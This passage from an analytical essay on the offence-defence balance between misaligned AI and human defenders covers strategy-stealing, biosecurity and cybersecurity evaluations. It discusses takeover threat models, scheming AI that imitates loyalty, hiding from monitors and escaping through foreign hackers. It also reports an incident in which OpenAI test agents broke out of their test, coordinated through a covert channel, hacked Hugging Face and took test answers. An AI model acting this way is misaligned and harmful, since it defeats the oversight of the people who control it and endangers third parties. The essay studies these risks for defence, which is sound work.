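Multiplying probabilities can also favour defenders. If an attack has to get past three independent layers of defence, each of which stops it 90% of the time, it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. Ten technologies with three such layers each would give defenders a 99% chance of stopping everything. This is the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which the holes in one slice rarely line up with those in the next. otto.barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that the model fails if victory in a single domain is enough for a takeover, because success there can disable the layers everywhere else. They conclude that the overall balance is uncertain and that people could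 face an existential threat even after developers had solved alignment.

### When more investment helps the defenders

AI will probably multiply the effort of both attackers and defenders, and this can change the outcome even if the ratio of their resources stays the same. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and software attacks to show that growing investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a small army defending a long border leaves gaps. As both armies grow, the invader can at first send more soldiers through the gaps, but eventually the defender has enough soldiers to close them.

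A simplified version of the software case shows how this works. Suppose a program has ten flaws and the two sides spend equally on looking for them, so that each has the same probability p of finding any particular flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance of success |
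|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

At first, the attacker gains because hardly anyone was finding flaws before. Later, the defender has repaired almost everything the attacker could find. The two sides have equal resources in every row. With more flaws, the defender has to search much more thoroughly to be safe. With 1,000 flaws, the attacker would still succeed 63% of the time if each side had a 99.9% chance of finding any given one.

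This pattern could reconcile much of what Barak and his critic believe. Barak's view may fit the bottom of the table, while the next few years may look more like the middle. The critic expects a very high ratio only for "some intermediate period of technological development" and doesn't think defence is at a large disadvantage in the long run. But he warns that long-run safety might require extremely expensive measures, such as having everyone live inside a sealed high-security laboratory.

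The later rows depend on defenders being able to repair the flaws they find. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way. So if both sides discover a weakness in the human body, it may help only the attacker for years. The model also holds the number of flaws fixed, whereas Scher argues that new technologies keep adding more.

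### Defenders who hold back

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI researcher Steve Byrnes (2022) is pessimistic even about a world with powerful, well-behaved AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least roughly human ability across most tasks.) He argues that attack is often easier than defence, and that people may not trust their own AI enough to let it do what defence requires. Responsible owners are reluctant to use AI aggressively, and making it safe may make it less powerful. Some defensive measures could work in principle, but he doubts that anyone will take them, and some would be disastrous if they went slightly wrong.

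Nuclear weapons are an example of attack being easier than defence. An out-of-control AI could try to provoke a war between states that already have nuclear weapons aimed at each other. It would not need to build anything, while the defenders would have to block every way it might deceive a government. A friendly AI could perhaps reduce the risk by taking control of the weapons, but no nuclear power would allow that, and a mistake could start the war the AI was trying to prevent.

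The law restricts defenders as well. Otto.barten and Martin ask what kind of organization a defensive AI would belong to. A private security firm's AI could remove intruders only from its clients' computers. A police AI could act only after someone had broken a law, and only in its own country. An army's AI could act abroad, but that might start a war. Operating legally also has advantages, such as public trust, open access to money and the cooperation of the authorities, so the law doesn't always favour the attacker.

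Byrnes's argument implies that technology sets only a lower limit on the cost of defence. If the cheapest defence is politically unacceptable, the offence-defence ratio depends on the cost of the best defence people will permit. What people will permit could change after a disaster, as it did during the pandemic, but only if enough defenders survive.

### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people can lower the ratio deliberately. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposed that society speed up technologies that favour defence, such as better air filters, early warning of epidemics and more secure software. He wants defences that don't require a central authority, because that authority could itself become a danger.

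Two years later, he applied this to *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project. In its darker ending, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases and use drones against the survivors. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) points out that medicine in the scenario cures cancer and ageing by January 2029. He finds it implausible that after another year and a half of even faster progress, people would still lack a wearable device that makes and injects treatments for any infection in real time. Robots and new manufacturing methods would also let communities make far more of their own equipment, so an attacker couldn't disarm them by cutting global supply chains. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can at least put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

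He also gives a rough calculation for nearer-term defences. Cleaner air might reduce the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, instant tests threefold, because infected people would know to stay away from others, and medicines that strengthen the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce it 18-fold. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so the average would fall to about 0.8, which is below the 1 needed to sustain an outbreak.

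The factor for cleaner air may be too optimistic. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) Efficiently Inactivates an Airborne Pathogen in a Room-Sized Chamber*, Eadie, Hiwar, Fletcher and colleagues (2022) reported that ultraviolet lamps removed about 98% of the microbes in the air. But in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*, Shoubridge, Brass, Crotty and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal lamps in South Australian care homes and found that the rate of infection was only about 9% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. If we replace Buterin's fourfold reduction with this 9% reduction, the three defences together reduce spread only fivefold, and each person with measles still infects three others. Killing microbes in a test chamber is a poor guide to preventing infections, though better lamps in more rooms might do much more.

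Buterin acknowledges that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life or the mosquito-sized killer drones that the scenario predicts. His case is therefore strongest against diseases that spread through the air from person to person, and it doesn't cover the critic's example of an organism that destroys crops. It also depends on the second-strongest AI being loyal and its owners installing the defences before the attack.

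### Biological defence today

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes a RAND study, which found that biology currently gives attackers a distinct advantage. Defenders are ahead mainly in resources. They have more money and laboratories, and they can share research openly while attackers have to work in secret. This lead could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to get. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) consists of difficult practical questions about laboratory work. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialties, and the best AI model did about twice as well. Defenders can use this help too, but they may gain less from it because they generally have more experts already.

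Amodei attributes the attackers' advantage to the fact that a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize testing, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. AI won't easily change this. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but regulators did not authorize the first vaccines until December. More intelligence could hardly have sped up the design, and might have shortened the wait for authorization only a little. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* therefore recommends faster regulatory review of vaccines and treatments.

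Even a much faster response might come too late without other defences. If cases double every three days, a single case could in theory become more than eight billion in 100 days. If masks, clean air and distancing lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, there would be only 32 cases after 100 days. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues for more work on defences that work against many diseases and need no action during an emergency. Such defences also weaken Scher's argument from many threats, because one air filter can help to contain several of his ten technologies at once, although a filter that fails may fail against all of them.

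Defenders can also try to stop an attack before anyone releases a disease. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for something dangerous. Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a repair before publishing, and the improved software caught about 97% of the redesigns most likely to work. Defenders found this weakness first and mostly repaired it, as Barak hopes.

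How much a 97% detection rate helps depends on what happens after a detection. If companies only refused suspicious orders, an attacker with a 3% chance each time would probably succeed within a few dozen attempts. If the first detection led to an investigation that stopped the attacker, the attacker's overall chance of success would be 3%. But this defence works only if every supplier checks its orders and reports what it finds, and an AI with its own laboratory would not need a supplier.

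## Whether defenders can match an attacker's methods

If an attacker is gaining influence by some method, defenders can use the same method, so they don't always need a countermeasure. Defenders with more resources than the attacker should gain more from it. This idea is called strategy-stealing, and it comes from a proof the mathematician John Nash found in the 1940s about Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board.

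Hex cannot end in a draw, so one of the two players must be able to force a win. If it were the second player, the first player could place a stone anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow the winning strategy. If the strategy called for the cell that already held the extra stone, the first player could place another anywhere else, because an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then be sure of winning, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

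The proof works only if both players have the same moves and an extra move can't hurt. In chess, an extra move can hurt, because sometimes every legal move is worse than doing nothing. In modern Go, the sides aren't symmetric, because the second player usually gets extra points to make up for starting late. Even in Hex, the proof shows that the first player has a winning strategy but not what it is. Defenders could likewise know that a good strategy exists and be unable to find it.

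### Shares instead of victories

Jessica Taylor proved a related result for groups in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, players each choose an action, and the rules divide a fixed total among them without favouring anyone. Suppose one player is hostile and the other 99 work together. If each of the 99 independently chooses actions the way the hostile player does, every player, including the hostile one, can expect 1% of the total.

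When the attacker's side has several players, the defenders divide into as many groups of that size as they can. If there are q such groups and each copies the attacker, the defenders can expect at least

q/(q + 1)

of the total. With 60 units against 1, that is about 98%. But if the misaligned AI in the example world captures the commercial compute, 60 units face 40. The defenders can form only one group of 40, with 20 units left over, so the theorem guarantees them only half.

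A commenter on *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* pointed out that defenders sometimes can't do better than this. Suppose five players start with a dollar each and choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the other colour divide the money. If two allies choose different colours, the other three do best by splitting two to one. Together they end up with $2.50, which is 50% of the money for 60% of the players.

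A larger group can also get more than its proportional share. Suppose 100 players each choose one of 1,000 options, and those who choose the most popular option split the total equally. If 99 players secretly agree on a random option, the one hostile player has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, and would then get a hundredth of the total. Its expected share is 0.001%. An attacker is therefore not guaranteed any minimum share, although Taylor notes that a small group probably finds it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse.

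Her theorem has two limits that matter outside games. First, the defenders have to know something about how the attacker chooses its actions. Second, real actions depend on circumstances, so a government can't just repeat what an AI does on rented servers. It would have to copy how the attacker turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor leaves open what that would mean.

### Christiano's version

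In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) makes the assumption required to apply the argument to AI: for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, people with similar resources have an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money and compute are flexible, while a factory that can only make paperclips is not.

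Defenders would need AI that was as good as the attacker's at finding ways to gain influence. It would find the same opportunities, so they wouldn't have to watch the attacker and imitate it. This argument holds only if people start with most of the resources, their AI is about as capable as the attacker's and really works for them, and whatever helps the attacker would also be useful to people with different goals.

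Christiano offered this as an assumption to use in other arguments and was interested in how it could fail. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested in a comment on the post that it was closer to a goal, since researchers would have to make it true. Even if they did, people could suffer enormous losses while keeping 99% of the influence.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* makes a similar case. Humanity has all the power now, so AI can end up with all of it only if people first give some away and can't get it back, which would be a mistake if they didn't want to lose it. This is reassuring if people can avoid such mistakes, but a single company's mistake could lose that power for everyone. Handing authority to an AI may also be profitable for each firm that does it but a mistake for humanity.

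### Ways the assumption can fail

Christiano worries most that people may not be able to build AI that serves them. If every powerful AI ends up trying to make paperclips, building a more powerful AI is a good way to make paperclips but a poor way to achieve anything else. He is also particularly concerned that people will give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. In both cases, the defenders would have fewer resources than they thought.

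Other failures arise because people are easy to hurt and influence. An AI that doesn't need people can threaten them with a plague. If an AI takes its goals from people, an attacker can redirect it by persuading its owners to want something else, which wouldn't work on an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. People could protect themselves by living in isolation and not talking to strangers, but few would accept that. Machines depend on electricity and spare parts, however, so it isn't clear which side is more fragile in the long run.

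The two sides may also want different things. An AI that cares little whether people survive can take risks with dangerous technology that people would refuse to take, and it may bargain harder. It may also care more about the distant future, though Christiano argued that this greater patience would give it only a one-time advantage. If people set aside half their resources for the long run and spent the rest on themselves, their 99 to 1 lead in resources over the AI would fall to about 50 to 1 and stay there.

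Wei Dai wasn't sure the advantage would be limited in this way. If people spend a little every year instead, the loss compounds. Suppose the AI's resources grow by 10% a year and people's by only 7%, because they consume the difference. If people start with 99 times the AI's resources, they have about 6 times as much after a century. People could stop this by saving more, but they would have to keep doing so for generations.

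Dai's most serious objection was about AI that accepts correction. An AI that respects its users' wishes also has to respect their mistakes. One likely mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy that a misaligned AI is using, in which case users might refuse to let their own AI use it too. Christiano replied that users could ask for something much broader than a particular plan, such as making money and ensuring that they keep control of it. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described far narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano said those requests belonged to a step in training. He expected the AI that people finally used to learn from an even smarter system, which would know as much as any misaligned AI about which resources were worth having.

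A loyal AI could find good strategies this way, but its users still have to decide whether to let it carry them out. If they approve only the strategies they understand, they will lose those whose value only a superintelligence can see. They could approve those on trust, but then they need to be right that the AI is loyal.

### What good behaviour costs

Defenders might also be able to copy an attacker's methods but unwilling to. Suppose they hold 90% of the world's compute and a misaligned AI holds 10%. The defenders use a third of their compute to make their AI trustworthy, which leaves 60%. They then lose half the value of the rest by waiting for people to approve what the AI does, which leaves the equivalent of 30%. Their advantage has fallen from 9:1 to 3:1.

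If the defenders spend a fraction s on safety and lose a fraction d of the remaining value to delay, a resource ratio of R becomes

R(1 − s)(1 − d).

The table applies the same two losses to the example world and uses the simplest contest success function for the attacker's chance of winning.

| | Ratio before | Ratio after | Attacker's chance before | Attacker's chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
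| The two developers against the misaligned AI | 60 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 90% of compute against 10% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 10% | 25% |
| After the attacker captures the commercial compute | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 40% | 67% |

Defenders with a large lead can hold to standards of good conduct and still be favoured to win, but if their lead is already small, the same standards could make the attacker the favourite.

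Nobody knows how much compute it would take to make AI trustworthy. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the leading company uses 3% of its compute for safety, and its two rivals use 7% and 9%. The share rises to 20% once the government brings the American companies together, and at that level a 9-to-1 advantage falls only to 7.2 to 1. In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak thinks that monitoring an AI may take more computation than the AI's own work, which would cut the ratio by more than half. But monitoring can also catch the attacker, so some of this compute strengthens the defence directly.

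Design choices can matter as much as compute. In a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, one company keeps its model's reasoning in readable text because a more efficient method would make misbehaviour harder to catch. Although it has more compute, it falls behind a competitor that uses the efficient method. It catches up only after another company's safety research helps it use that method without the misbehaviour. Real companies could face the same choice.

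### Waiting for approval

How much time an AI loses waiting for permission depends on how often it has to ask and how long each wait lasts. If it works for an hour and then waits an hour, it loses half its time. It loses only 4% if it works for 24 hours between one-hour waits, and 96% if it waits 24 hours after each hour of work. A faster AI loses more work to the same wait because it could have done more in that time.

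Delay could also decide the result. In the earlier Lag-Attack-Defense example, the defence was ready on day 18, before the attack on day 30. If governments took two weeks to approve it, it would not be ready until day 32, two days after the attack.

People can avoid much of this by approving some actions in advance, such as repairing any known software flaw. This would suit the kind of AI Barak wants in the Windows on Theory essay, which follows detailed written rules exactly where they are clear and does what ordinary people would find reasonable where they are not. He accepts that this rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm instead of reporting an attack. Barak thinks people should decide when to break the rules. Following the rules makes the AI more predictable, but a clever attacker would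 look for situations in which they were clear and wrong.

### Crimes and threats

Lawful defenders can't copy an attacker that steals money to rent servers. otto.barten and Martin observe that theft can be very profitable and that few people do it for a living because it is illegal, so honest businesses can't drive an AI out of theft by competing with it. Defenders could still block this method by securing banks and checking who rents servers. But they would have to block it nearly everywhere, and an AI might need only a small income to prepare a takeover.

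Governments could pass laws that give defensive AI more freedom to break into other people's computers, but otto.barten and Martin warn that such laws might endanger citizens. They also point out that an AI's owner might want it to take over, perhaps because the owner thinks it would run the world better. Such an AI might succeed by manipulation, without breaking any law. Developers could give their AI to the government, which has more legal powers, but the government's leaders would then control an AI strong enough to defeat all the others.

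Defenders would usually gain nothing by copying a threat of mass harm, and doing so would also be wrong. If a misaligned AI threatens to release a disease, defenders can't deter it by threatening to release one too, because the AI can't fall ill and may not care whether people do. They would have to threaten something it values, such as its hardware or its chance of getting a share of the resources in space.

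### Advantages on each side

The AI Futures Project scenario gives its author's view of the advantages each kind of AI has. Loyal systems have truth and human support. Misaligned systems are free to cause harm, so they can concentrate on whichever fields favour attack. They can also act alone, while a loyal AI has to ask permission or give up plans that break laws and norms. A footnote adds that not being bound by law or honesty helps misaligned systems most in propaganda, and helps them frustrate the American side's plans despite having fewer resources.

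Truth helps defenders because a false account has gaps that someone can eventually find. Finding them takes time and unaltered evidence, and the scenario's investigators have neither. So truth might help defenders little in a conflict that lasted weeks, but much more in one that lasted years.

Human support is probably worth more, because people own nearly all the world's compute and can decide who uses it. But it helps defenders only if people know which system deserves their support. The scenario's loyal AI is behind at first and overtakes its opponents only because the American government gives it far more compute.

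### Does trustworthiness pay for itself?

The calculation above assumes that compute used for safety adds nothing to what an AI can do. Barak disagrees in the Windows on Theory essay, where he calls safety one of an AI's capabilities. As people give AI more to do without supervision, an unsafe system becomes less useful. He also compares AI to doctors and lawyers, whom people trust partly because they follow codes of conduct. A hospital might let a reliable AI manage its records but refuse to use a slightly more capable one that was unreliable. To restore the defenders' 9-to-1 advantage from the earlier example, trustworthiness would have to triple what they achieved with the rest of their compute.

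Barak doesn't expect the market to produce trustworthy AI in time. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to reduce deaths per distance travelled about a hundredfold. Airlines also only had to measure whether passengers landed safely, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

A further problem is that a scheming AI would try to look as reliable as a loyal one. If it succeeded, customers who pay extra for trustworthiness would pay the same premium for the scheming system, and the defenders' ratio would stay at 3 to 1. Its developer might even spend less on safety, because tests would seem to show that the problem was solved. Barak's reply therefore works only to the extent that people can tell trustworthy systems from good imitations.

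Honesty may make this easier over time. The AI Futures Project scenario suggests that if one generation of AI is honest about its own behaviour, its developers will notice when training starts to change its goals and can correct this before they build the next generation. It describes the process as brittle, because other goals that emerge in training can outweigh honesty. The process also can't help developers whose first system was already lying.

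### The cost of secrecy

Strategy-stealing can also fail for the attacker, because an AI that is hiding can't use some of the defenders' methods. A lawful AI company can borrow billions, hire thousands of people and build a huge data centre. A hidden AI can't do the same without someone asking who the customer is, which rules out most of the ways people have built large organizations.

If secrecy reduced what the attacker in the example could do by two thirds, its 10% of compute would be worth only 3.3%, and the defenders' advantage would return to 9 to 1. An AI that pretended to be loyal might lose even more, because it would have to spend most of its time on the work its owner gave it. If it could divert only 5% of its effort to its own plans, the defenders' advantage would be 60 to 1.

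In the AI Futures Project scenario, the misaligned system keeps escape as a last resort because copying itself to outside servers would leave it with little compute, no powerful allies and no excuse if anyone caught it. Instead, it lets foreign hackers steal it, which gives it a large data centre, a partner and a way to deny involvement. An AI attacker can therefore avoid many of the disadvantages of hiding if it finds a powerful host that believes they are on the same side.

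Attackers don't always lose much by hiding. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, coordinated for days through a channel they had set up themselves. Attackers lose more by hiding when people watch more closely, so monitoring can weaken them even when it detects nothing.

An AI hidden inside a company also has limited time to act, because developers replace their models often. otto.barten and Martin quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks a model expecting replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Defenders would then be more likely to face a weak early attempt, which could warn them about later ones. But a scheming model might instead try to give its successor the same goals, and that successor would have more compute and a longer record of apparently good behaviour.

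## What cybersecurity shows when both sides have AI

Cybersecurity is the one field where capable AI systems already attack and defend real targets. By contrast, board games have fixed rules, past wars had humans on both sides, and the numbers for engineered diseases are mostly guesses. In cybersecurity, researchers can count the software flaws that AI finds and repairs, and victims can reconstruct an attack from their records. The results also matter directly in the example world, where the misaligned AI's best chance is to break into the commercial data centres.

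### Finding flaws and repairing them

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to encourage using AI to protect open-source software. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The organizers had planted flaws in real software, and the teams' programs used language models to find and fix them. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, the programs ran for about 143 hours without human help.

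ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the programs found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. The success rate depends on how many flaws were planted. DARPA's announced percentages imply 63, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70.

| | Number | Share of 63 | Share of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 | 86% | 77% |
| Planted flaws repaired | 43 | 68% | 61% |

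Either way, this was a large improvement on the semifinal a year earlier, when the programs found 37% of the flaws and repaired 25%. But in the final they still left 11 of the flaws they found unrepaired. An attacker with the same programs would have found those 11 too, and might have needed only one of them.

The programs also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote 11 repairs for real flaws, all in Java software. They repaired none of the six they found in C, the language of most operating systems.

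DARPA put the average cost at $152 per successful task and the average repair time at 45 minutes. Each new repair cost more than that, because several teams could succeed at the same task and a report on a flaw also counted as a success. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different repairs of planted and real flaws. That is still within the normal range of rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws, from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

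DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million more for finding and repairing flaws in important open-source software. They had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that DARPA also released four of the seven programs to defenders immediately and planned to release the others within weeks. Attackers can also use public programs to find flaws, but the ability to write repairs mainly helps defenders.

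### Contests with an opponent

Nobody attacked the software during DARPA's final, but in an attack-and-defence contest each team has to protect its own copy of some flawed software while trying to break into its opponents' copies. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025), a study led by the security company Alias Robotics, compared AI agents in the two roles. The defending agents repaired flaws more often than the attacking agents broke in. But the defenders' advantage disappeared when they also had to keep the software running for its users and shut out every intruder.

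The offence-defence ratio depends on what the defenders have to keep running during an attack. A defender can stop almost any intruder by switching the machine off, but a hospital needs its patients' records. Suppose an AI repairs a flaw 60% of the time, but half its repairs break something that users need. Its useful success rate is then 30%. If attackers also succeed 30% of the time, the defence is no better than the attack, even though it looked twice as good.

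*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes matches between AI teams, in which Alias Robotics' own model, alias1, played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines. Each team had one agent attacking and one defending on each machine, and a match lasted 20 minutes. Attacks rarely succeeded. This is weak evidence that defence is easier, because 20 minutes may be too short for a serious attack, and newer models are much better attackers than these.

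### Attacks on an undefended network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gives attackers more time in its tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI first used short exercises in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of them.

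The harder test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them. It did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done, according to The Decoder.

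But these networks had no security staff responding to the attack and no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but can't say whether the model could succeed against a well-defended one.

Even a small chance of detection at each step could greatly reduce an attacker's success rate. Suppose defenders have a 3% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps. It would get through all 32 unnoticed 38% of the time (0.97^32), so a model that succeeds in 60% of undefended attempts would succeed in about 23%. With a 10% chance of being stopped at each step, the model would succeed about 2% of the time. At that rate, an attacker that could make 20 independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding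 at least once, unless the defenders learned from its failures.

Computing power helped the attacker. Mythos Preview kept making progress up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt, and AISI expects a higher limit would have helped it further. Researchers need tests that include defenders to find out how much of this advantage a defender's computing power can cancel. AISI is building some with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

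### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face had its own AI to help defend against an attack by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026. The table combines accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | The agents | The defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June to 6 July | took control of an internal OpenAI software store | OpenAI received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, then closed the route |
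| 8 July | reached the internet through a different flaw | |
| 11 July | broke into Hugging Face | |
| 12 July | spread further, although many had stopped running | |
| 13 July | lost their access | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19–20 July | | OpenAI noticed an attack on its own systems, then found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate serious security warnings from routine ones, and connections between several warnings revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face therefore detected and ended the intrusion in less than two and a half days.

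That was still slow compared with the agents. OpenAI found that they went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings during the attack, but the company did not connect them quickly enough. The break-in also happened on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

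OpenAI took much longer to notice, although it owned the computers the agents were running on. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It found evidence of its own agents' involvement only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, for instance, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to a test in which agents were using the software store as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop it.

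OpenAI had the more capable AI but hadn't set it to watch the agents closely. OpenAI believes its product safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. The test ran without them because the company wanted to measure everything the models could do.

Two events ended the attack, and defenders caused only one of them. Many agents stopped at once, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know why. All 11 agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then or stopped soon afterwards. Recorded actions fell by about half that day, to 3,892.

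On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents and cancelled the passwords and keys they had stolen. It also asked Modal, a cloud computing company, to shut the agents out of a customer's system they were using as a base. Because these were only the agents that remained, the attack doesn't show that Hugging Face could have shut out all 700 while their coordinators were still running.

The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates an advantage of owning the system under attack. Hugging Face could disconnect machines, replace every credential and start again from clean copies. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS's *SEC536*. An intruder can't shut the owner out this way unless it has nearly complete control of the system.

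The agents opened five customer datasets, which seem to have held answers to the test, and copied four of the company's private code repositories. They could also have changed some of that code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes in what it publishes. An AI trying to do damage rather than improve a test score could have done far more harm with the same access.

### The defenders' head start

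Developers can help defenders by giving them a strong model before attackers have one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview along with Project Glasswing, which ARY News describes as a security-testing alliance with rival AI developers and other companies. OpenAI runs its public models with programs that block high-risk cyber requests, so people outside the company can't use all the models' capabilities.

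A head start is long enough if

time to find a flaw + time to write a repair + time to install it < time until attackers have a comparable model.

AI has greatly shortened the first two steps. In DARPA's final, the average repair took 45 minutes. But installation can take months because it depends on thousands of separate organizations. For example, Microsoft issued a repair for a Windows flaw in March 2017. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later and disrupted many organizations, including hospitals across England.

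Organizations often have good reasons to delay installing an update until they have tested it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Even OpenAI was late to fix an operating-system flaw that was already public, and on 19 July 2026 agents used it to take control of one of the company's machines.

We can estimate what such delays would mean in the example world. Suppose half of the commercial data centres that still need a repair install it every H days. After a head start of T days, the share without it is

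2^(−T/H).

Suppose also that the misaligned AI then captures every data centre without the repair, while the other commercial owners stay out of the conflict.

| Head start | Half of the rest install every | Still without the repair | Developers' compute against the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 90 days | 79% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 120 days | 90 days | 40% | 3.6 to 1 |
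| 120 days | 30 days | 6% | 17 to 1 |

These numbers are invented, but the formula depends only on T/H, so installing repairs three times as fast helps as much as a head start three times as long. Faster installation may also be easier to achieve, because defenders can work on it themselves, while the head start depends partly on how quickly rival developers catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that to take only months. The head start for a given level of ability ends once someone publishes a similarly strong model for anyone to download.

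Publishing a patch also alerts attackers to the flaw. An organization that installs the patch late may therefore be in more danger than before its release, especially if AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit the flaw.

Restrictions on strong models can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. With its help, the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the stolen passwords in the records never left its systems.

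The attackers had no such restrictions. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test, and nobody outside the company could use the model that did most of the work. For those few days, the strongest AI was on the attacking side, and the defenders couldn't use even the best public models for their analysis. An open model was good enough to explain the attack afterwards, but that is easier than stopping it.

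Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model and prepare to run it themselves before an emergency, but it doesn't conclude that developers should remove their safeguards. Running a capable model may be difficult for small organizations. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader worried that small companies without expensive hardware would be helpless, while another replied that four small machines could run GLM-5.2. Developers could also approve trusted defenders in advance, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that a company may not learn that it needs approval until it is under attack.

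### Can defenders run out of flaws to repair?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, defenders eventually repair nearly every flaw an attacker could find, but the July attack shows that this point may be far away. OpenAI closed the agents' route into its software store on 5 and 6 July and restarted its tests on 7 July. The repair worked, but by the next day agents had reached the internet through another flaw in the same product.

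The product's other users benefited somewhat from the attack. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the maker's next release listed eight flaws with credit to OpenAI's staff. Every customer that installs the release gets those repairs. An attacker that uses a new flaw risks revealing it, and may then be unable to use it against any target. But a patient attacker could use each flaw rarely and keep the others in reserve.

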